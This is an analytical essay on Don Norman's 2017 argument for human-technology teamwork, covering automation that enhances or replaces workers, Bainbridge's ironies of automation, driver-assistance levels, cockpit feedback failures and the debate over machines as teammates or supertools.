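# Don Norman on human-technology teamwork

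## What Norman argued in 2017

Human-technology teamwork is Don Norman's term for work in which a person and a machine do different parts of a task and keep responding to each other. In *Design, business models, and human-technology teamwork* (2017), Norman urged the people who run corporate research to think less about the controls and displays between a person and a machine and more about how the two share the work.

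Norman studied engineering and psychology before moving into design. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Norman, 2024) lists two degrees in electrical engineering, a 1962 doctorate in mathematical psychology and a job as a vice president at Apple from 1995 to 1997. Designers know him best for his book *The Design of Everyday Things*. When the article appeared, he headed the Design Lab at the University of California, San Diego.

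A human-machine interface (HMI) is the set of displays and controls through which a person operates a machine and sees what it is doing, such as the keypad and countdown display on a microwave oven. In human-centered design, the designer starts from people's needs and abilities and tests successive versions with them. The usual illustration is a door that people push when they should pull. Such a door is called a "Norman door", a name that people now give to any poorly designed object, according to San Diego Home/Garden's *Meet Don Norman*. Instead of putting up a sign that reads "push", a human-centered designer would watch people struggle with the handle, fit a flat plate on the side that needs a push, and watch again.

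Norman's advice to think less about interfaces was a change of emphasis. The Society for Technical Communication (STC) quotes him as saying in 1986 that users' needs should dominate the interface, and the interface's needs should dominate "the design of the rest of the system".

He gave that advice to research managers, most of whom were not designers. Euchner (2017), in *The future is already here—it's just not evenly distributed*, introduced the issue as editor of *Research-Technology Management*, a journal that research and development practitioners had founded for one another. To open the journal's 60th year, Euchner had invited commentaries from well-known writers on innovation. *Innovation Management*, the publisher's announcement, lists Norman alongside Henry Chesbrough, who wrote about open innovation, and Robert Cooper, who wrote about product development. The occasion explains much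 about Norman's article, which reports no study of his own and cites only a news story about Uber and his own 1993 book. He offers advice based on long experience, and readers have to look elsewhere for tests of his factual claims.

### Automation that enhances people

Norman begins with his years at Apple, when web browsers and Wi-Fi were new, and says that the changes under way in 2017 are even more exciting. Cheap sensors, better chips, telecommunications and machine learning had combined to automate tasks that people long thought no machine could do. He writes that more and more jobs involve passing tasks back and forth between people and machines, supervising machines, or being supervised by them.

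He therefore asks research directors to make three changes. They should distinguish automation that replaces people from automation that enhances them, and favor enhancement for most skilled work. They should put designing teamwork ahead of designing interfaces. And they should broaden their idea of design, which for engineers means specification, to include how people use a product and, ultimately, how the company makes money.

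Norman accepts the roboticists' rule that machines should take over work that is dirty, dull or dangerous. He objects that engineers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. A person then has to fill the gaps in the machine's performance, with the precision and timing the machine requires, and watch it continually in between so as to take over when necessary. People are bad at all of this, and when they fail, the company blames human error. Norman calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the failure was built into the job.

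A week later, Norman (2017) repeated the charge for general readers in *Technology Forces Us To Do Things We’re Bad At*, applying it to car accidents. People commonly blame some 90% of these accidents on human error. Norman calls this explanation a myth and traces most accidents to the same engineering mentality. In both pieces, he argues for reversing the order of work. Designers should begin with what people can do, build technology to take over the parts people do badly, and let people decide on the high-level goals and constraints.

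Norman writes that the combination of mathematicians and their calculators is "far superior to either one alone", and he extends the claim to intelligent machines in general. He concludes that companies should redefine jobs around the combination of person and tool, and that designers of intelligent tools should think of them "as collaborators, not as replacements".

### From interfaces to teamwork

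Norman wrote little about teamwork in the article, despite its title. The word appears in the title, one heading and one sentence of the text, and he never defines it. His example is a design program that proposes solutions after an engineer states goals and limits, then changes its proposals as the engineer encourages some and discourages others. He adds a paragraph on medical diagnosis, where he expects the same approach.

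Norman's example suggests a rough definition of teamwork. The person and machine each do, in his words, "a very different part of the task", they go back and forth, and the person sets the goals and judges the results. This definition is loose enough to include someone who types a web search, looks over the results and rewords the query, which few people would call teamwork with a search engine. Norman's design program goes further, because it would learn from the engineer's reactions and might arrive at a solution the engineer had never imagined. But he does not say whether the learning, the unexpected solutions or the division of labor alone makes it a collaborator, so the article gives no way to tell whether other software qualifies.

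Norman still chooses his words carefully. He calls machines "collaborators" twice, but he calls them tools throughout. He never calls them teammates or partners in this article, whatever he wrote about machine partners elsewhere. In one sentence he uses both words, advising designers to think of their new intelligent tools as collaborators. This advice is about how designers should think, and it doesn't commit Norman to any view on whether a machine has intentions or cares how the task turns out. One online index files the article under "Human Machine Teaming", a phrase he does not use in it, so readers who find it there may expect a bolder thesis than the one he defends.

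Norman still considers interfaces important. In his conclusion, he asks that a design provide a good conceptual model, meaning that it give people a sound idea of what is happening inside the thing they are using. He also asks for feedback and visibility, so that people understand the machine and feel in control of it. He points out that it is fairly easy to design something that works while everything goes well. These features matter most after an accident or a mistaken command, when a poor design leaves people confused and therefore likely to make more errors.

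These are all qualities of a good interface. An engineer working with the design program would still need a screen to state goals, compare proposals and see why the program had dropped one of them. So "less" and "more" in Norman's advice are best taken literally, as referring to how much attention each subject gets. The teamwork he describes would demand more of an interface than a microwave oven does, because the person has to follow a machine that keeps changing its proposals.

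### Design that includes the business model

The business part of the article gets less notice than the part about teamwork, though Norman gives it a good share of his space and it is closest to his readers' jobs. He starts by complaining that engineers use the word "design" for the detailed specification of a component, while the public uses it for making things look pretty. He had read a newspaper article in which someone preferred good design to good function, and he nominated the remark on Twitter as the "stupid statement of the week" because he thinks a design that functions poorly is a poor design.

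Norman uses "design" to mean finding out whether a company is solving the correct problem for the people who will use the result. He thinks this applies to nearly every product, including those that seem to have no users. Somebody has to install and repair the machinery, aim the satellite dish, usually by hand, and read the electronic medical record, often in a hurry and while distracted. Yet companies tend to bring designers in at the end, to improve the product's appearance. Norman wants them involved from the beginning, when they can still find out that the company is about to make the wrong product.

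Norman calls the business model "the preeminent design issue". Designers who study what customers need may find that customers need something the company does not sell, or would rather pay in another way. Early in the article Norman offers a slogan for the coming economy, "Everything as a Service", and ties it to cloud services and to the chips and sensors now inside almost every product, but he does not develop it. The phrase usually means that a company charges for the use of a product over time instead of selling it once. An office might pay for printed pages, for example, while the manufacturer keeps the printer. This would make good design more valuable, because a printer that confuses its users and needs constant service calls costs the manufacturer more when the manufacturer still owns it and the customer can cancel.

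Norman's one business example is Uber. He writes that the San Francisco taxi market was worth around $140 million a year before Uber, and that Uber took $500 million, according to its chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Norman got both figures from a January 2015 news report, which survives in a reprint, Business Insider's *Uber CEO Reveals Mind-Boggling New Statistic*. Kalanick had given them at a conference in Munich the day before the report.

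The journalist Kevin Roose immediately asked whether the $500 million was total fares or only what Uber kept after drivers took their 80% (SFist, 2015). It was almost certainly total fares. Uber's own worldwide revenue in 2014 was $495 million, while leaked figures reported in PYMNTS's *Uber Financials Breakdown* put worldwide fares at $2.91 billion. Total fares are the right figure to compare with the size of a taxi market, and on Kalanick's numbers San Franciscans were spending more than three times as much on Uber as the whole taxi trade had been worth. The comparison relies on one executive's word, but it fits Norman's point that people had begun to use Uber in ways they would never have considered for a taxi.

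The example fits less well with the rest of the article. At a 2014 conference, Kalanick said that Uber was expensive because passengers paid for both the car and "the other dude in the car", according to a transcript in Stratechery's *Uber 2.0*. Self-driving cars would remove that cost. Uber's engineering director later told Bloomberg that the goal was "to wean us off having drivers in the cars". Business Insider's *Uber CEO says self-driving cars will create more jobs, not destroy them* reported this remark alongside Kalanick's insistence that new kinds of jobs would appear. Driverless taxis have since arrived, many of them from Uber's rival Waymo. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, cites an estimate by the research firm YipitData that they account for 15% of the value of ride orders in San Francisco.

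Norman might not object to automating driving. He lists it among the tasks that automation is eliminating, and it is arguably dull and certainly dangerous. Still, after several pages arguing for automation that enhances people, he holds up as a model a company that expected to save money in the future by replacing them.

Norman tells research directors that good design raises productivity and can "drive competitive advantage", but he never compares the profit from enhancing workers with the profit from replacing them. A company's finance department would ask for that comparison first, and its absence is the largest gap in the article.

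In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) share Norman's preference and illustrate the choice with imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One tool guides an uncertified worker through every step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job. Another advises a trained mechanic on which tests to run and handles the paperwork. An airline might buy either, hoping for cheap and reliable repairs. But American aircraft mechanics had median pay of $79,000 in 2024, so a tool that makes their training unnecessary would obviously appeal to their employers.

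Acemoglu and colleagues offer an argument that supports Norman. A machine that replaces an expert has to be nearly flawless, but one that assists an expert can be useful even if it is fallible, as a stethoscope is. The Hamilton Project, which published the paper, adds in a summary that such tools arguably benefit firms too, because they let workers produce more value. But Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that leading firms see more money in automating expertise than in making it more valuable. The Hamilton Project acknowledges that the evidence on where AI effort is going is anecdotal. Acemoglu is blunter about the companies that sell the technology, and MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that their business models "are not really aligned" with helping workers. If he is right, Norman was correct to tell research directors to look at the business model but too hopeful about what they would find.

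The evidence about companies that buy automation is firmer. *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers’ wages* (Dizikes, 2026) describes research co-authored by Acemoglu on the United States since 1980. It found that firms often used automation to replace employees who earned more than comparable workers elsewhere, rather than simply automating where productivity would gain most. A manager in such a firm could accept everything Norman says about productivity and still choose the machine that replaces the worker, because it saves the firm that worker's wage.

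## Which tasks should go to machines and which to people

Norman prefers automation that enhances people because he thinks people and machines are good at different things and should divide the work accordingly. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which parts of a task go to each. In the 2017 article, Norman describes machines as fast, reliable and never bored, and people as creative, alert to their surroundings and good at handling the unexpected.

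When engineers automate whatever they can, they ignore the differences between people and machines. The work they leave to people often requires machine-like precision or vigilance (sustained attention to a task in which almost nothing happens). People are bad at both, and Norman blames the designer when they fail.

In *People-Centered (Not Tech-Driven) Design*, Norman (2018) wrote that he could believe human error caused 5% of fatalities, but that a figure of 90% must mean something else is wrong. He argued that investigators stop when they find someone who did the wrong thing and never ask why the person did it. That complaint is fair, but the 90% figure is weaker evidence of bad design than he thinks. People do nearly all the driving, so their mistakes would turn up in most crashes even if the cars were very well designed. To show that the design is at fault, one has to show that people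 make fewer mistakes when the job is designed differently. Norman makes a better argument in the same essay, using aircraft cockpits. Early cockpits had confusing displays and controls that contributed to fatal errors, and he credits the rarity of airline accidents today to designers who rearranged cockpits and procedures around what pilots can do.

Norman's favorite example of a good division of labor is the calculator. In his piece for general readers, he admits that he is certain to slip somewhere in several pages of arithmetic. A calculator does not slip, but it cannot decide which problem is worth solving, turn the problem into equations or judge whether the answer makes sense. The example works partly because the person and the calculator take turns, which Norman doesn't mention. The person can spend a week framing the problem and never has to take over a half-finished calculation and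 complete it within two seconds.

The roboticists' rule that machines should do dirty, dull and dangerous work, known as the "three Ds", can conflict with Norman's main argument. The rule sorts tasks by how unpleasant they are, while Norman's argument sorts them by who does them better. Firefighting, for example, is dirty and dangerous, but it is also full of the unexpected events that he says people handle best. An engineer can use the rule to identify work that people would be glad to give up, but not to determine whether a machine can do it.

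### Why people make poor supervisors

The best-supported part of Norman's argument is his claim about the tasks left to people after automation, and he credits much of it to the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied industrial plants in which computers ran the process and a human operator stood by. Designers who thought the operator unreliable tried to remove him, but left him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. He ended up with what she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little help in doing them.

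The main task left to the operator was to watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

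The operators' other task was to take over when something went wrong, and automation made them worse at that too. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran the plant smoothly might now overcorrect and make it oscillate. Operators of automated plants also lacked a feel for the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Yet an emergency takes more skill than normal running, because something is already wrong with the plant. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

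Her argument holds even when the machine works well. A better machine gives the operator less practice and less reason to pay attention, which is why the problem has outlasted the control rooms she wrote about.

### Driving as the hard case

Norman (2014) took up the same problem in *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk to engineers of automated vehicles. When automation fails in an airliner, he said, the aircraft may be six miles up, and the pilots can have several minutes to work out what is wrong. They also train in good simulators, often every six months. A driver has one or two seconds and has probably had no training since passing a driving test. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 88 to 176 feet in that time.

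Norman had argued in 1990, from cases in airline cockpits, that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete. A driver whose car has steered itself correctly for hundreds of hours will reasonably stop watching the road. The driver is then out of the loop, no longer aware of what the automation is doing and so not ready to take over. Norman expected partly automated cars to have fewer accidents, but he thought those accidents were likely to be big, involving many vehicles. He offered no crash data for this, and little existed in 2014.

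His target was the scale of automation levels that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, had published in 2013:

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatically | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with one function, such as stability control | Drives |
| 2 | Combines at least two functions, such as speed control and lane centering | Watches the road, ready to take over |
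| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Stays available to take over after a comfortable interval |
| 4 | Drives the whole trip | Chooses the destination |

Norman objected that such a scale starts with what the machine can do and leaves the rest to people. He quoted the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which had complained in 2012 that such levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, also doubt that these frameworks help in designing highly automated systems.

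Every driver needs to know whether it is safe to stop watching the road, and the scale still provides that information. Norman also goes too far in blaming the difficulties on level 1 as well as levels 2 and 3. Stability control intervenes when a driver starts to skid, but the driver keeps driving throughout, so the machine fills a gap in human performance, as Norman recommends.

For the years before cars become fully automated, Norman proposed "collaboration, not supervision". The driver would keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go, while the car worked out the precise steering and braking. The car would also signal when it was nearing its limits, perhaps by vibrating the seat. Norman expected drivers to stay engaged in the driving because they would always have something to do.

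This might work when trouble builds slowly, as when fog thickens over several miles, but it seems less likely to help in the emergency on which Norman built his case. A driver who has just chosen a speed may still have missed the cyclist that the car's sensors also missed, and a driver who seldom steers will be out of practice at swerving. Bainbridge had a stricter rule for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She wrote that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

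Her rule points toward the outcome Norman wanted. He called himself a fan of the completely automated car and expected it to reduce deaths and injuries dramatically. This fits the rest of his argument, since driving is dull and dangerous and a passenger has nothing to supervise. He preferred to enhance people when the work was skilled and they did it well, and he never counted long hours of watching a highway as that kind of work.

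By 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary business in some cities, including San Francisco, while automation in many other cars still only assisted a human driver. Norman had thought that cars would have to go through the dangerous middle stages of automation before becoming fully automated. Driverless taxis avoid the worst of these stages because they have no driver who must start paying attention and take over. Their operators can limit where the cars drive instead of leaving part of the driving to a person.

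The economist David Autor and Google's James Manyika have since generalized the point in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). They argue that if a machine is designed to automate a whole task and fails, it also makes a bad collaborator, because it was not designed to support a person. They cite the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, as designed. The pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, faced at least 19 warning and caution messages and put a sound aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered.

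Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tires when pilots land with the display than when an automatic system lands the plane. They don't think collaboration is always better, and they say it would be ridiculous to pilot an office elevator. They advise against designs in which a person does nothing until everything depends on that person.

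### The list from 1951

Norman's comparison of people and machines follows a famous earlier one. In 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the US government on the future of air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) judged people better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after years, reasoning from examples to general principles, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at fast and powerful movements, routine work, calculation, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once.

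Norman's lists are close to a shorter version of this one. Fitts and colleagues also anticipated his worries about vigilance, but they concluded, more boldly than he did, that machines should monitor people, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Their precedent was the railroads, which had long left people to keep the traffic moving and relied mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. Equipment could similarly stop an air traffic controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The controller would still do the work, and so would stay alert and in practice. For a car, this seems more promising than Norman's arrangement, in which the machine drives and the person gives it directions.

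Later researchers have often treated the list as an insult to people. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that such comparisons take the machine as the standard and make human variability look like a defect, even though systems work only because people adapt to what designers failed to foresee. As evidence of this attitude, they quote Fitts as complaining that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". But the quotation comes from an early mechanics textbook, not from Fitts. The chairman of the sponsoring committee quoted it in his foreword to describe a view that psychologists were abandoning. He replaced it with the principle that "machines should be made for men", which is close to Norman's own view.

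Hollnagel and Dekker make a stronger case about adaptation. They describe anesthesia teams who received a new monitoring system for heart operations and had to relabel, calibrate and rearrange it before every procedure to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. A list of human and machine strengths would not have included this setup work, because the new system created it.

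The best-known objection to dividing work by strengths comes from Dekker and Woods (2002) in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses the nickname for the list of those strengths, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot move a task from one column of the list to the other and expect the rest of the job to stay the same. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask how to make people and automation get along together.

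Norman can reply that he wanted companies to redefine jobs around their new tools. A calculator changes how a mathematician spends the day, and Norman thinks the change is for the better. He could agree with Dekker and Woods on most practical cases, including that of the driver whom automation turns into a bored supervisor.

But the reply is only a partial answer, because Norman still tells designers to give machines the parts of a task that people are bad at, as though those parts were known in advance and would not change. Bainbridge's operators became bad at controlling the plant because a machine had taken over that work. A designer who then consulted a list of human strengths and weaknesses would count this as another weakness and therefore another reason to automate.

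de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They say it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate a function when a machine does it better. They add that theories of human-machine partnership give an engineer no definite answer about whether to automate a particular function. That makes the list useful to Norman, whose readers had products to build. But Fitts himself later called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading", and he and his co-authors had warned in 1951 that they could not foresee what machines might do.

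### Norman's lists in 2026

That warning applies to Norman too. Both of his lists describe the machines of 2017, and AI has since blurred them from each side.

Norman considered reliability the main strength of machines, but AI models are less reliable than earlier machines. Autor and Manyika warn that a chatbot can confidently give misleading or false information, and that novices, who often treat it as an oracle, struggle to spot the errors. Calculators did not pose this problem, because someone who could not do long division could still trust the answer.

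Errors of this kind bring back the vigilance problem. Someone who checks the work of a model that is usually right will read many good answers for each bad one, and nothing will mark the bad one. Checking every answer can also use up the time that the model saved, as Autor and Manyika point out. Norman's advice to let machines do what requires unfailing accuracy was sound for calculators, but with a language model it may leave a person supervising again.

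Even before Norman wrote, machines were gaining abilities that the comparison had credited to people. Fitts and colleagues had said that nobody had built a machine that could reason from examples to general principles. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite machine learning that did so and statistical predictions that competed with human judgment.

Curiosity seemed safer to leave to people. In January 2017 Norman wrote that machines had none and that it was "apt to be many decades away". Less than ten years later, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out in *TasteVal* to compare how well AI models and human experts choose experiments. They recruited 24 experts with directly relevant experience, paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. An AI coding program ran the experiments the experts chose. The best human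 attempt on each problem became the expert standard.

Those experts worked on problems that somebody else had chosen, whereas Norman had said people should decide which problems to solve. Autor and Manyika also think people have an advantage in judgment. They say experts have tacit knowledge, a sense of the situation and an ability to weigh consequences that lie outside the data, and they found that the AI models of 2025 lacked all three. But they expect the boundary between human and machine tasks to keep moving as AI improves.

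Norman's claim about framing and evaluating problems therefore still has informed support, though Autor and Manyika offer an opinion, not a measurement. His forecast about curiosity is harder to judge because he meant a machine that leaves its task to explore something new, and a test with set problems can't be used to check for that. But choosing informative experiments is much of what makes curiosity useful to a scientist, so his guess of "many decades" may well be too long.

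No one knows how long people will keep their advantage in judgment, so a company that designs jobs around it may have to redesign them soon. Norman's case against turning people into monitors is more durable, because it depends on the limits of human attention, which do not change with each new model. His advice to let people set the goals may also last, though for a reason he does not state. People may want to set their own goals even when a machine could do it well. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, would expect to keep choosing the destination however well the car could predict it. Bainbridge made a similar point when she observed that efficiency is not the only consideration in automation, since the public will not accept some risky systems without a person in them.

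## What a machine must do to be a teammate

The 2017 article never defines teamwork, but Norman (1989) had already described its main ingredient in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper on aviation accidents written for a Royal Society meeting and published the following year. He blamed automation that did not keep the crew informed, whereas critics of the time blamed many industrial accidents on too much automation.

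One of Norman's cases was a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power over the Pacific in February 1985. This would have pulled the nose to the right, but the autopilot corrected for the pull until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots regained control, and it was badly damaged.

Another crew was luckier. In a report filed in 1987, the captain of a three-engine airliner described a flight at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who managed the fuel, mentioned that the level in tank 3 was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the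 wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the lost weight without alerting the crew.

Norman then imagined two flights, one in which the captain hands control to the autopilot and another in which the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both flights are automated. If an engine weakens, the autopilot compensates and the crew finds out only by chance. Norman expected the first officer to say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more" and to wonder aloud why. Even without a diagnosis, that remark would prompt the captain to look for the cause while the aircraft was still level.

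### Speaking up without nagging

The comparison implies three conditions for a machine partner. It should report its own state, especially how hard it is working to keep things normal. It should mention anything odd, even when it can't explain it. And it should do both without becoming what Norman called a nagging "back-seat driver".

A machine can report its state without people noticing. Norman gave an example in his 2006 talk *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*. About an hour after the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, its navigation system lost contact with the satellite antenna. The system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The display showed "DR" in small letters but kept giving the position in large numbers, to within about 60 feet. Some 30 hours later, the ship was 17 miles off course and ran aground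 near Nantucket. The warning was visible to anyone who looked closely, but people had no reason to look because the position seemed so precise.

A machine that comments on oddities is harder to build. The second officer's remark was useful even though he did not know why his gauges disagreed. Norman granted that any competent programmer could make a machine warn of that particular leak. The difficulty was catching the next anomaly, in some other part of the aircraft. To do that, a machine would need to know how the aircraft's systems fit together and to monitor its own monitoring, and in 1989 nobody could build that for the general case.

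Norman thought the usual remedy, the alarm, was a good example of what not to do. Each instrument set off a buzzer or a message when a reading crossed a single threshold. The alarms multiplied, and many were unreliable. He wanted something closer to the chatter of an experienced crew, which is continuous and varies with the people and the problem.

Norman explained that engineers left feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer whose autopilot holds the aircraft level has met the specification. Only the crew needs to know how much correction that takes, and only when the autopilot is about to fail to keep the aircraft level.

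### When the partner is human

Norman included one accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer had remarked that they were too low, and the captain had not replied. But the captain rarely replied and often flew low. He was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. In fact the captain was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack.

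The investigators cited an earlier United Airlines study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during a simulated approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

Norman used the Cape Cod crash to show that automation was not the real problem. The crash also weakens his thought experiment, which assumes a first officer who speaks and a captain who listens. The first officer did speak, but he was used to getting no answer, so he learned nothing from the captain's silence. A partner of any kind has to respond reliably enough for a missing response to be informative.

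A footnote to the paper also complicates Norman's argument. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer failed to notice the turned control wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. Ordinary cockpit work distracted him, and the wheel was a poor cue anyway. Norman was still planning a formal experiment on his two imagined flights, so his account of the talkative first officer was only a prediction.

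These cases suggest that feedback matters more than having a partner. Human partners miss cues, or see them and keep quiet. A simple gauge showing how far the autopilot had turned the wheel might have saved the China Airlines crew from their dive, even though a gauge is not a teammate. A partner becomes worth having when something goes wrong that the designers didn't think to display.

### The trouble with middling intelligence

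Norman concluded that the automation of 1989 was powerful enough to take over work from people but could not handle every abnormality. It was also not intelligent enough to keep the crew informed. He therefore thought engineers should make it either less or more intelligent. When his critics said there was too much automation, he replied that it was "not powerful enough".

Whether automation counts as full or partial depends on the job. Although a thermostat is far simpler than an autopilot, Norman classed it as full automation in his 2006 talk because it does its whole job without anyone standing by. He said in the same talk that there should be only two levels of automation, full and none, though he later softened this view for partly automated cars.

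As a claim about overall safety, this goes too far. Norman acknowledged that airline accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and the autopilots of those years were the middling kind. His claim is more convincing about what happens when the automation fails. A crew flying by hand would have felt the engine weaken, and a better autopilot would have alerted them, but the one they had kept them from feeling the change and gave no warning. Yet his cases also suggest a third choice, which is to keep the middling machine and improve its feedback. That was the practical option for an engineer in 1989, since nobody knew how to build the more intelligent one.

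### From two monologues to a collaborator

In 1989 Norman treated conversation between crew and machine as an unsolved problem. By the time of his 2007 book he sounded much less hopeful. In the 2006 talk, given while he was preparing the book, he described driving a winding mountain road while his wife braced herself against the dashboard. He told her not to worry, but he would have slowed down if the car had tightened the seat belts and beeped. Sherry Turkle, an MIT scholar of people and technology, asked him why he trusted his car more than his wife.

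Norman answered that he could ask his wife what was wrong, or reassure her, but could do nothing about the car. He said that people command machines and machines command people, but "two monologues don't make a dialogue". People and machines lacked common ground, the shared knowledge, experience and goals that let two parties understand each other. People also interrupt, ask what the other person meant and correct themselves, but his navigation system allowed none of this. He could not tell it that he wanted scenery for the first half of a trip and no freeways for the second.

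According to a 2008 Times Higher Education review, Norman's *The Design of Future Things* concluded that people and machines cannot share common ground. Norman proposed "natural interaction" instead, meaning signals that people can follow at the edge of their attention. The reviewer thought this was little more than a brand name and some bland principles, such as "be predictable".

Seven years after the book, Norman praised human-machine teamwork in *The Human Side of Automation*. His example was a system that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed for a disaster-rescue contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers aimed for the best performance from people and robot together, rather than from the robot alone. Norman did not say whether the robot shared common ground with its operators. The robot may not have needed to, if the designers had already worked out who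 would depend on whom and for what.

Since 2023 he has used several words for AI. In *The Future of Technology*, a chapter of his latest book, Norman (2023) wrote of machines "becoming collaborators and assistants" and quoted, with approval, a National Academies study that treats an AI system as part of a team "rather than simply a tool". In an August 2024 interview, Product Powwow's *Don Norman*, he described asking Microsoft Word to shorten a commencement address. It cut some things he thought important, but he did not mind, because "it's my assistant" and he was "still in charge". He added that today's AI "has no understanding" and that people should trust it but verify its output.

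He went further in Imminent's *Imagination Power*. "They are not tools: they will be collaborators", he said of AI systems, and he expected people to achieve things with them that "neither could have done alone". The interview is undated, though it describes the 2023 book as his latest. It might have come before or after the interview about the commencement address, so it can't show that he first saw AI as an assistant and later as a collaborator.

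He probably held both views at once, as the phrase from 2023 suggests, and they are compatible. "Assistant" describes who gives the orders and "collaborator" how the two work together. The first officer in his thought experiment is both. The sentence about tools is also partly a forecast, and he warned the interviewer that he might change his mind.

Norman also told Imminent that AI is "a machine that thinks", which is hard to reconcile with it having no understanding. He does not explain in either interview how machines overcame the lack of common ground that had ruled out real collaboration in 2007. A possible answer comes from the 2024 interview, where he says he can now tell a machine "that isn't what I meant" and have it try again, which he could never do with his car. This provides a way to repair misunderstandings, but it does not give the machine his experience or goals, which were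 also part of common ground.

### Teammates or supertools

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set a higher standard than Norman's, though four of the five later worked on the rescue system he praised. They started from how people work together. Team members agree, usually tacitly, to pursue shared goals, clear up misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They also have to predict and redirect one another's actions and maintain common ground.

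A machine that met all ten challenges would make its intentions obvious, recognize the intentions of others, negotiate over goals and help direct people's attention. It would also limit the time and energy that coordination takes. Klein and colleagues saw no machine, existing or expected soon, that could enter fully into an agreement to work this way. At best, they thought, machines might someday join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking words literally and missing much of what is going on.

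Like Norman, they worried about automation that invisibly compensates for trouble, such as ice on a wing, until it nears its limit. But they also saw a problem with his remedy, feedback that adapts to the people receiving it. A machine that keeps adapting becomes harder to predict, and its operators may then be reluctant to adapt to it.

Norman could answer that a machine can be a useful partner without meeting all ten challenges. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had named only two essentials: people need to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it smoothly. Norman's 1989 conditions cover the first but not the second. Perhaps he took redirection for granted because pilots can switch an autopilot off. The omission matters more for a machine pursuing a long task on someone's behalf, because the person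 may want to change its course without starting again.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the teammate metaphor altogether. In *Human-Centered AI*, slides for a workshop on human-AI teaming, Shneiderman (2021) gave as one reason that "only humans are liable, legally and morally". He prefers supertools, his word for powerful automated systems that stay under human control and are not presented as partners. He calls machines that a person operates from a distance "tele-bots". His examples include the da Vinci surgical system, whose maker states that "robots don't perform surgery". The surgeon performs it by guiding the instruments from a console.

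*Book Review* (2022), from HFES, a professional society for human factors, describes Shneiderman's aim as the most automation that still leaves people in close control. He wants systems that people can understand, predict and control, with audit trails that let them retrace a machine's steps after an error. Much of what Norman asked for in 1989 fits this description, and an autopilot that displayed its corrections would be a good supertool.

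They differ over what the word "teammate" leads people to expect. Klein and colleagues observed that people often infer what a teammate is thinking from their own thoughts, and that this usually fails with machines. A captain who thinks of the autopilot as a first officer may assume that it would report anything strange, and take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. This is a strong argument for Shneiderman's vocabulary, at least until machines do report such things.

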